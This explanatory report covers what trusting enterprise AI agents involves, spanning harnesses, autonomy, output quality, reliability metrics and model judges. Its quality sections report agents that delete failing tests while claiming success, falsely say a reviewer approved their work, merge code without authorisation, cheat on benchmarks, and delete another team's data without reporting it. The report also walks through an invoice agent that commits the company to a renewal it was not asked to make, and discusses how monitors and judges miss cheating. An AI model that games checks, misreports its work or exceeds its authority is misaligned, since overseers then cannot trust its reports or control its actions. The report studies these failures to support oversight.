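# Trust in Enterprise AI Agents: Output Quality, Safety, Human Control and Blast Radius

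## What an enterprise AI agent is and what trusting one involves

An enterprise AI agent is software in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out a series of actions in a company's systems to pursue a goal someone gave it. A chatbot can explain the refund policy to a customer, while an agent can also look up the order, check it against the policy, issue the refund and write to the customer.

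IMDA, the Singapore agency that regulates media and information technology, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what counts as an agent, though most definitions include some independent planning and action over several steps. IMDA revised the framework in May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) as a model that works out for itself how to get the result, unlike older automation, which follows a fixed script.

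### The agent loop

Agents run on a loop, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user types a goal, such as adding a diagram to a project's documentation. The harness, which is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and working environment, puts that request into a prompt. It adds standing instructions, a list of available tools, and a note on the current folder and what the agent may do there. Together these make up the context, which is the only information the model has besides its training.

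The model then produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that displays a file. The model produces only text, so it cannot run the command itself. The harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the updated prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call.

Anthropic gives an office example in which an employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, and files the claims one by one until the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The model's context now contains the rejection but not the amount of the cap. A sensible next step is to ask the employee whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, and then try again.

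One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, each depending on earlier results, so an early misreading can affect many later steps. A long job can also fill the model's context window. Codex resends the entire history with every call to the model, and when the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary. Something the user mentioned in the first few minutes may then reach the model only as part of that summary.

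The loop also ends with a message that is easy to mistake for the result. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, and that the closing message signals only that the agent has finished. Similarly, an agent may report that it paid an invoice when it didn't, so someone has to check that the payment was made.

### What the harness, tools and credentials contribute

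People use the word "harness" loosely. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes the loop, the tools, the handling of context and the guardrails. A week later, Anthropic's post on trustworthy agents used the word for the instructions and guardrails alone. On either definition, the harness is one place where a company can put rules that do not depend on the model's judgement. For example, a model may fail to follow a prompt telling it to flag any expense over a hundred dollars, but code can block larger claims regardless of what the model does.

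A harness may have few limits of that second kind. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent. Codex, for example, runs commands in an isolated environment called a sandbox, but the sandbox applies only to the built-in command-line tool. External tools that the user connects have to enforce their own restrictions.

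A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, a payment interface or a command line. Without an expense tool, Claude can read a receipt but not file it. IMDA uses the term "action-space" for everything an agent's tools and permissions allow. A tool may only read records or also change them, and it may stay inside the company's systems or reach outside services. Some agents have a whole computer and browser as their main tool, so they can do more or less anything a person could do at that computer.

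Credentials are the keys, tokens and passwords that give an agent access to a system. A payment tool needs a valid credential to move money and returns an error without one. The credential also determines whose name appears in the records. If an agent uses a finance manager's login, its actions appear under the manager's name, so OpenAI wants agents to have their own identities.

Autonomy is how much the agent does between one point of human involvement and the next. It is a separate matter from the range of actions open to the agent. IMDA describes four arrangements:

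- A person directs and approves every step.
- The agent asks before significant steps, such as any payment.
- The agent asks only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount.
- The agent asks for nothing, and someone may audit its actions afterwards.

An agent that can pay any supplier but needs a signature for each payment has a wide action-space and very little autonomy, while one that reads public company filings all night unattended has a narrow action-space and a lot of autonomy.

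### One invoice, handled three ways

OpenAI, which sells agents and so has a stake, uses an invented example of invoice processing to show what is new about them. An employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd, and then either proceeds or asks someone. Conventional software applies fixed rules to the same fields, at any volume, and stops when the input does not fit. An agent can read the invoice together with the related correspondence and continue where the software would have stopped, which is the flexibility the company is paying for.

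Suppose the agent now finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, which would hold up the invoices. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and take it to whoever signs contracts. Conventional software would stop because it has no rule for renewals. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its goal and try to pay for it.

Suppose an agent may pay listed vendors up to $5,000, and a contract renewal costs $1,200 (both figures are illustrative). If the agent pays for the renewal, every check passes because the credential is valid, the vendor is on the list and the amount is under the limit. The company now has a contract that nobody with the power to sign contracts decided on. The checks worked correctly, but a credential, a payee and an amount don't show whether a payment settles an existing debt or takes on a new obligation.

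Access to the payment tool therefore determines only what the agent can do. Whether it may commit the company depends on the task that someone with that authority gave it, and here the task was to process invoices. A clerk with a company card could pay for the renewal too, but would hold back because they have a sense of what the job covers and might have to explain the charge to a manager. The older software needed no such restraint because it could do only what its developers had written down. OpenAI's remedy is to tie the agent's authority to the task and to require independent approval, meaning a person's consent before the action takes effect, for anything that creates a new commitment. The agent can then process routine invoices without that approval but needs it for the renewal.

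Renewing the subscription might be the right decision. A lapse could cost more than $1,200 in delays, and many managers would thank an assistant who had dealt with it. The objection is that the agent made the decision. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, similarly argues that when an agent sends emails or modifies files, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether the output is correct. IMDA also lists erroneous actions and unauthorised actions as separate harms.

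Rich Isenberg, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, calls agency "a transfer of decision rights" in the firm's *Trust in the age of agents*. The phrase fits the invoice case well, although consultants have an interest in making the change sound momentous. Isenberg's phrase doesn't specify how many rights to transfer, and every choice has a drawback. As Anthropic observes, an agent that stops whenever something unplanned happens loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. But an agent that always continues will at some point misread what its user wanted.

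### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. For a company, trust matters once it becomes a decision to rely on the agent, for example by letting it pay invoices without prior review. Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. A company may let a poor agent handle its payments after a good sales demonstration, or keep a good agent in a trial for a year because nobody dares to deploy it.

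*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in relation to a "contract", meaning a stated expectation about a system's behaviour. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system with respect to that contract if they believe it is capable of this and accept being vulnerable to what it does. Trust therefore applies only where something is at risk. On this account, "we trust the agent" is incomplete without stating what the agent is trusted to do. A company might trust it to match invoices to purchase orders, or to leave legal contracts alone, and needs different evidence for each.

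Trust is warranted, in their terms, when trustworthiness causes it. They suggest testing this by measuring people's trust, making the system worse, and measuring again. Trust should fall if it came from the system's performance, but will stay the same if it came from an attractive interface. A company could try something similar in a pilot by swapping in a weaker model and checking whether people's confidence changes. Trust that exceeds trustworthiness leads to misuse, while too little trust leads to disuse, meaning that people don't use a sound system.

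Jacovi and colleagues wrote about AI models, but whether an agent keeps the contract depends on more than its model. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) disputes the assumption that safety belongs to models. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent system as S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H is the harness and E is the environment, meaning the files, databases and other systems that actions affect. The harness checks each action the model requests and either blocks it or executes it, which can change the environment. Safety is a property of all three together. However bad its judgement, a model can corrupt a file only if it has write access, such as through a full command line.

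The invoice agent can keep the contract "never renew a subscription" even with an erratic model, provided the payment system rejects renewals. Without that check, the agent may break the contract even if its model is careful.

It also limits what a company can learn from tests of the model alone. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that the safety behaviour of the same model could change once it was placed inside a scientific agent. It recommends testing the assembled agent, and testing it again whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the logic coordinating them change. Model-level tests of performance are limited too. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that the ranking of harnesses varies across models and benchmarks. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), many leaderboards hold either the model or the harness fixed, so they never measure how the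 two interact. A buyer who picks the top model from such a leaderboard may be running a combination that nobody has scored. Most of an agent's capability still comes from the model, so a good result on a model-level test is a reasonable place to start.

Human checks are also part of the deployed system. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical small code change that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the change before accepting it, the main concern is whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code, and the developer will probably notice if it doesn't. If the agent commits the same change without review, a subtle mistake may go unnoticed until something fails in live use. The company then needs to know how bad such a failure would be and whether the agent will do as well on its next unreviewed change. The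 same code therefore requires different evidence depending on whether someone reviews it. This example hardly needs experimental support, but the framework that V and colleagues build on it is conceptual and has not yet been tested in experiments.

### Four questions

A decision to rely on an agent depends on four questions. The first is whether its work is correct. For the invoice agent, this means paying the correct sum to the correct supplier, for something the company owed, within the company's payment rules. The second is whether the work will be correct again. The agent should make the same payment if the invoice has a new layout or spells the supplier's name differently, and one good run is weak evidence that it will.

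Trusting an enterprise AI agent involves knowing what can go wrong, how far the harm can spread, and who can step in. One mistaken payment of $1,200 is a nuisance, but a wrong account number saved to the supplier's record misdirects every later payment. An agent's blast radius is the harm it can still do with all enforced controls in place. Someone must be able to refuse an action before it takes effect or halt the agent partway through, and must have enough information to know when to do so.

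Isenberg's checklist for executives is close to this, covering outcomes, behaviour and control. It puts unintended side effects under outcomes, but there are grounds for asking about harm separately, because competent work is poor evidence of safe work. For *V³AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 212 coding tasks that each contained a risk, such as a software package that steals credentials while it installs. They paired every task with a harmless version that kept the same workflow but removed the risk. Automated checks established what had happened, for instance whether a planted fake credential had reached an outside server.

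Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 92.0% of the harmless twins and caused verified harm on 20.9% of the risk tasks. Feng and colleagues scored a risk task only if the agent had passed its twin, so no agent could look safe merely by failing to finish the installation. They also placed every trap in the path of the work, so 20.9% is not an estimate of how often the agent does harm in ordinary use. The results do show that an agent can do well on the first question and badly on the third. An agent can also do badly on the first and well on the third. An invoice agent that never manages to pay anyone will never pay the wrong supplier, but it is safe only in what Bisconti and colleagues call a trivial sense.

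## Output quality: whether the work is right and how anyone can tell

Output quality is whether the finished work is correct, complete and within the company's rules. An invoice agent can pay the right supplier the right sum and still fail if it pays two weeks earlier than company policy allows. The industry often uses the term more loosely. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of people who build agents, also counts relevance, tone and consistency. Consistency belongs with reliability because judging it requires repeated runs of the same task.

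### Kinds of failure

Sometimes the result is wrong. Lovable builds whole apps from descriptions in ordinary language. In February 2026 Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, examined a teaching app that Lovable had featured on its own site, and found that its access check let in people who had not logged in and blocked people who had. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* reports that strangers could also delete accounts and send bulk emails.

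Khan suspected that the error came from AI-generated code that nobody had properly reviewed. Lovable replied that every project comes with a free security scan before publication, and that developers decide whether to act on the results. An earlier scan of 1,645 Lovable apps also found that 170, or about one in ten, had flaws that let anyone read personal information.

Work can also be incomplete, which is harder to notice when the agent reports that it has finished. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent assigned to update a set of tests. It updated most of them, deleted one that kept failing, and told the user, with a green tick, that the tests were converted. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, so anyone who read the full transcript could have found it.

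Zhang, of the research lab Transluce, looked for this sort of overselling in 8,600 real coding sessions. Severe cases, meaning flagrant or consequential ones, appeared in 1.8% of sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat but only 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. The sessions differed in users, models and tasks, so neither figure is a general rate.

In the same sessions, some agents breached policy by merging code into a project's main branch without authorisation, and some by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The code may have been fine, but a company that requires review before a merge would still count this as a failure, because the rule exists so that nobody has to take the author's word that the code is right.

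Invented facts are a distinct kind of failure because the company's records may contain nothing to check them against. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching between devices logged them out. One wrote to customer support and got a reply from "Sam", an AI bot, saying that Cursor was limited to "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as quoted by eWeek. Cursor had no such policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the story spread among developers, some of whom reported cancelling their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell apologised for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was looking into a bug behind the logouts.

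The invented policy was believable because it explained something that was really happening. Sam was closer to a chatbot than an agent, and the harm came from customers believing it. An agent with access to customer accounts could also have enforced the policy.

### Passing the check without doing the job

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, if a company scores a support agent on closed tickets, the agent could close them without solving the customers' problems.

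*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much cheating can inflate a score. Kouremetis, of the security firm Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises in which the agent has to obtain a secret string called a flag. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the test system's files. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of skill.

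Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. With the strictest wording, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still cheated, and the instructions made four models cheat more.

Companies choosing a model can now compare cheating rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing firm launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The developer's name doesn't reliably predict a model's rate, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

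The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. It counted a run as cheating if the agent tampered with the scorer, reached the goal in a way that undermined that goal, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It freed up the space, but it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

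With so few repetitions, the individual rates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the models near the top could easily change. Uncertainty of that size is far too small to explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates come from Gray Swan's scenarios, so a company should not expect the same percentages in its own work.

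### How much quality holds companies back

In LangChain's survey, 57.3% of respondents had agents in live use, and 32% named quality as a top barrier to deploying them, more than named any other barrier. Slow responses came second, at 20%, although respondents at companies with more than 2,000 employees put security second. LangChain makes software for building agents and sells a product for testing and monitoring them, so it benefits when companies worry about quality.

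The survey was open to the public from 18 November to 2 December 2025 and drew 1,340 responses. Of the respondents, 63% worked in technology and 49% in companies with fewer than 100 people. Only 10% worked in financial services and 6% in healthcare. The results mainly reflect small technology firms whose staff were interested enough in agents to respond.

*AI Agents in Production 2025* (Cleanlab, 2025) found a much lower rate of adoption. Cleanlab, which sells tools for catching AI errors, surveyed 1,837 engineering and AI leaders in August and found only 95, about 5%, with agents in production. It screened out pilots and required live interactions with users. Adoption can't have grown from 5% to 57% in three months, so most of the difference probably comes from who answered and what they meant by "production".

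Both surveys are more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often the agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company that tried an agent in late 2025 and turned it down should probably try again.

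The index does not measure the error rate on any particular company's task, so it does not follow that Fable 5.2 gets 58.7% of its work wrong. The index covers eight kinds of work, including 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design and video animation, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), an automatically generated news item. An agent that can't animate a logo may still match invoices to purchase orders almost every time.

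The index also uses a different standard, which is whether a whole project is as good as a professional's. A set of building plans might fail because of one badly drawn room that an architect could fix in an hour. An invoice payment either matches what the company owes or doesn't, and a finance department may need 99.9% of payments to match, which the index doesn't test. A company can find its error rate only by checking a sample of its own work.

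### Ways of checking

Tests are the most direct way to check work that can be run. A test performs an action and compares the result with the expected one. Two requests would have been enough to test the Lovable app, one from a logged-in user and one from a stranger. Rules check the output against a fixed condition, such as whether the supplier is on the approved list. Applying them to every output takes almost no effort, but they cover only the conditions someone thought to write down. In the invoice example, the unauthorised subscription renewal passed every rule the company had.

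Experts can catch problems that no rule covers. An experienced accountant may notice that an invoice is odd before they can explain why. But experts' time is expensive, and their attention fades. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without real scrutiny.

The fourth method is a model judge, a second language model that grades the output, usually against written criteria. It can read every output and costs far less than an expert. In LangChain's survey, 59.8% of respondents used human review and 53.3% used model judges. Among respondents who already had agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation.

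How well these methods work depends on how soon the right answer becomes available. Code is unusually convenient because a developer can run it within seconds, on made-up data, as many times as necessary, and a crash during a test harms nobody. This is one reason to trust coding agents with more work than other agents of similar ability. The advantage disappears if the agent can change the tests, as the agent in Zhang's example did, so the tests should be kept where the agent cannot edit them.

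Suppose instead that an agent decides whether to insure a bakery against fire, and at what price. The insurer can't run the decision to see whether it works. If the price was too low, the insurer may start to find out only when claims arrive months later. Careful bakers have fires too, so the insurer needs to see the results of many similar decisions to tell bad judgement from bad luck. If the agent turned the bakery away, the insurer may never learn whether that was a mistake.

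By the time the results come in, the insurer may be using a different agent. Among the teams Cleanlab surveyed, 70% of those in regulated industries rebuilt their agent software at least every three months. At that pace, most of a year's claims record would come from versions of the agent that the insurer had already replaced.

In the meantime, the insurer can check whether the agent read the right documents and applied the underwriting rules. It can also ask an experienced underwriter to decide the same cases without seeing the agent's answers. If the agent and the underwriter agree, the agent's decisions are at least consistent with the company's existing practice. Both may still be wrong, however, and an agent that made better decisions than the underwriter would score lower on this measure than one that made the same decisions.

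### How far to rely on a model judge

A judge can assess only the material it is given. A judge given only Sam's email would have found a polite and plausible answer to the customer's question. It would have needed a list of Cursor's actual policies to catch the error. A judge that reads only an agent's closing message will miss a deleted test that is obvious from the full transcript.

Good judges take work to build. For the study of coding sessions, Zhang's team gave Claude Fable a description of each behaviour and some annotated examples, and had it write detailed criteria. The team then reviewed the criteria and rewrote them by hand where necessary. The judge marked whether the behaviour was present, whether it was severe, and whether the case was a "tough call". The team took particular care to avoid false alarms among the severe cases.

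Recent evidence gives little reason to rely on a model judge alone. Efroni warns that model judges and human inspection can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, used a transcript review tool to look for cheating in agent tests and had people confirm every successful case it reported, but accepts that the tool may have missed others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its model monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, and still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

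Both agencies are more certain of the cases they found than of how many they missed. Like companies, they can check whether a flagged case is a false alarm by reading one transcript, but to find missed cases they have to read every transcript that the judge passed.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are bad, and a judge catches 90% of the bad outputs but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

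| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 135 outputs, a third of which are false alarms. The other 865 pass with 10 bad ones among them, so the share of bad work falls from 10% to about 1.2%. At five minutes each, a person can review the flagged outputs in about 11 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. That trade-off works well for drafts of marketing emails, but ten mistakes in every thousand may still be too many for payments.

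As the agent improves, a larger share of the judge's flags are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are bad, the same judge catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 50 good ones, so more than four out of five flags are false. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong is likely to start approving flagged work without reading it closely. A better agent may therefore need a judge that wrongly flags fewer good outputs.

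The 90% is also an average over every kind of failure. If a judge catches nearly all incomplete work but hardly any invented facts, most of the ten bad outputs it misses will contain invented facts. If the judge and the agent use the same model, the judge may miss the same kinds of mistakes the agent tends to make, and the mistakes it misses may be the most convincing ones.

Rejected work can still lead other agents to cheat if they see it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. A company that runs agents in teams should therefore remove rejected work from any record the agents share.

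A company can estimate how often its judge misses errors by checking a random sample of the outputs the judge passed. In the example, a reviewer who reads 100 of the 865 passed outputs has about a 29% chance of finding none of the ten bad ones and wrongly concluding that the judge is perfect. The company can also mix in outputs it already knows are bad and count how many the judge catches. Efroni's benchmark similarly builds detectable loopholes into its tasks so that software can recognise when an agent exploits one. Planting errors is much faster than random sampling, but it only tests the judge on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

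## Reliability: whether the agent does the same thing next time

A company can estimate an agent's average success rate by checking a sample of its work. A 90% average is a poor basis for trust because it doesn't show which tenth of the work will go wrong, or whether the same tenth will go wrong next week. A reliable agent behaves consistently, withstands small changes, signals when it may fail, and fails without serious harm.

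### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each handle 90% of a company's invoices correctly. Foreign-currency invoices make up 10% of the total, and the steady agent always gets these wrong and the rest right. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of getting each invoice wrong, whatever its currency.

The company can deal with the steady agent's weakness by sending foreign-currency invoices to a clerk. No similar rule would work for the erratic agent, because nothing on an invoice shows whether the agent will get it wrong. The company has to either check every invoice or accept that one in ten will be handled incorrectly.

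If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and repeated runs are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers call pass@k. The probability that it succeeds in all k runs is p^k, which they call pass^k.

| | Average | At least once in 5 tries | All 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic agent | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

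The 99.999% matters if someone can throw away the bad attempts, as when a coding agent keeps trying until the tests pass. If an agent gets a payment wrong on the first attempt, the money has already left the account. All-k success is the better guide for payments, since every one needs to go right.

One advantage of erratic errors is that repeated runs can often correct them. The company could have the erratic agent process each invoice three times before paying, then pay the amount that at least two runs agree on. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three runs are right 97.2% of the time. The steady agent would produce the same wrong answer to a foreign-currency invoice all three times.

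Real agents fall between these extremes, and two with nearly the same average success rate can differ widely in how consistently they complete a task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Software checked whether the right records, and no others, had changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of runs, and Kimi-K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, in 57.37%. But GPT-6 Astra completed 46.89% of the tasks in all 20 runs, while Kimi-K3 completed 17.60%.

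Even Kimi-K3 was far from purely erratic. If it had had a 57% chance of success on every task, it would have completed about one task in 67,000 all 20 times. Data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, show a similar pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, that figure would have been about 60%.

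Many failures recur, but a company can keep those cases away from the agent only if it can recognise them in advance. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work, has a category of cases called "divert", and 11 of the 13 agents tested didn't get any of these cases right three times out of three. A company could send that category to a person. If the failed tasks have nothing visible in common, a list of them doesn't help much with next month's work.

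### How errors add up over a long job

Processing one invoice can take an agent dozens of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single error ruins the job, an N-step job succeeds with probability p^N. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 82% of 20-step jobs and 37% of 100-step jobs. At that rate, failure becomes more likely than success at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

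This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. If the agent or its harness catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, the effective success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and the agent finishes about 90% of 100-step jobs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also models errors that linger before they cause a failure, and finds that success on long runs depends mainly on how often the agent repairs them.

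*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks. The researchers work for Postman, which sells tools for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Success on the longest chains was 33 percentage points higher than multiplying the success rates of the separate subtasks would predict. Some of that gap may come from the benchmark's design. Many subtasks don't depend on earlier ones, and the typical successful run needed only 14 calls, so agents could probably skip some of the work that the multiplication counts.

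*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme case of repair, in which a system divided its task into the smallest possible steps and corrected errors as it went. This works when a job divides into small steps and someone can tell whether each one is right, but a decision such as whether to insure a bakery is harder to divide this way.

A success rate per step measured in a short test may be too optimistic for a long job. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested, and accuracy fell even on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of material in the prompt.

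*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that long runs tend to either go fine or go badly off course, and that researchers can't yet predict which.

Headline figures for the length of task an agent can handle usually refer to tasks it completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the tasks models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter. An agent with a headline figure of five hours might therefore reach 80% only on tasks of about an hour, and that success rate is still too low for paying invoices unattended.

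### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to measure all of this. The six Princeton researchers first circulated their results in February and revised them for ICML, a machine learning conference. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries judge reliability, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into twelve metrics.

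| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs have the same outcome; use the same kinds of action; take those actions in the same order; use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | The success rate holds up when tools fail; when data formats change; when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration); confidence is higher on successes than on failures (discrimination); the Brier score, which combines the two |
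| Safety | The share of tasks without a rule violation (compliance); how serious the violations are (harm severity) |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In tau-bench, the agent handles airline customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

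Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the team set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The results still varied, because rounding in the calculations can change slightly with how busy the servers are, and one different word early on can lead an agent to take different steps.

The team then tested the agent under harder conditions. In one round, a fifth of tool calls hit a simulated fault, most often a timeout. In another, the data format changed, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". They also had a model reword every request five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and a judge model checked the record of the run for rule violations.

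The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed. It also scores 1 if all five fail, because the metric looks only at whether the outcomes match. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. Over many runs, the steady invoice agent would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64, although both have the same average.

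The February version had a mistake in this formula that scored a task as zero unless all its runs had the same outcome, so its outcome-consistency figures are too low. The revised version corrects this. The team also found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file in the test system and from copies online, and blocked both before the final results.

### What improved and what didn't

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose rapidly over two years but reliability improved only slightly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Reliability improved more on tau-bench, perhaps because its tasks are more structured.

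Calibration did improve. Older models were often confident about work they had got wrong, while the stated confidence of recent models, especially Claude models, is closer to their real success rate. The newest models also broke far fewer rules. On tau-bench, the most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Consistency barely changed. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models can do a task in more ways and so have more room to vary.

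Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures didn't improve much either. An agent that claims 80% confidence in every refund, and gets 80% of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff choose which refunds to check. Discrimination is the chance that a random success has a higher stated confidence than a random failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate of the 15 agents succeeded 80.0% of the time but scored only 0.54 for discrimination. The highest discrimination score was 0.75. A company that plans to review only the cases its agent is unsure about should first check that the agent tends to be less confident in the cases it gets wrong.

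Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Reworded requests caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently can start a different web search and reach a very different result. This sensitivity is odd in agents that can recover from a server error, and it matters in customer service, where people word the same request in different ways.

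The overall gain in reliability looks small partly because of the scale. Overall reliability on the tracker ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. A bad agent can score highly on reliability by failing consistently, which narrows the range of scores. But the best agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect score, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31. The separate reliability metrics are more informative than the overall score.

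### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety has its own score:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

The judge model rates each violation, and Rabanser and colleagues convert the rating to a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst violation counts.

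An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with a severity of 0.5, scores 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99, the same as an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks with a severity of 1.0. Under the judge's instructions, exposing personal data typically counts as 0.5 and destroying data as 1.0. So 20 exposures of customers' data in 1,000 tasks would count the same as 10 irreversible deletions. A company could reasonably find either much worse than the other, depending on its backups and whose data it holds.

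Averaging safety into an overall score would hide the problem further. If safety made up a quarter of the score, a fall from 1.00 to 0.99 would lower the total by only 0.0025, which a slight gain in consistency would offset. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a separate hard constraint, so that an agent can't make up for destroying data by being more consistent.

The safety score can look reassuring even when its components do not. One agent on the tracker broke rules in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of about 0.5, and still scored 0.97. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping all the metrics separate and setting the minimum acceptable results before testing begins. Setting them in advance makes it harder to justify accepting a disappointing result.

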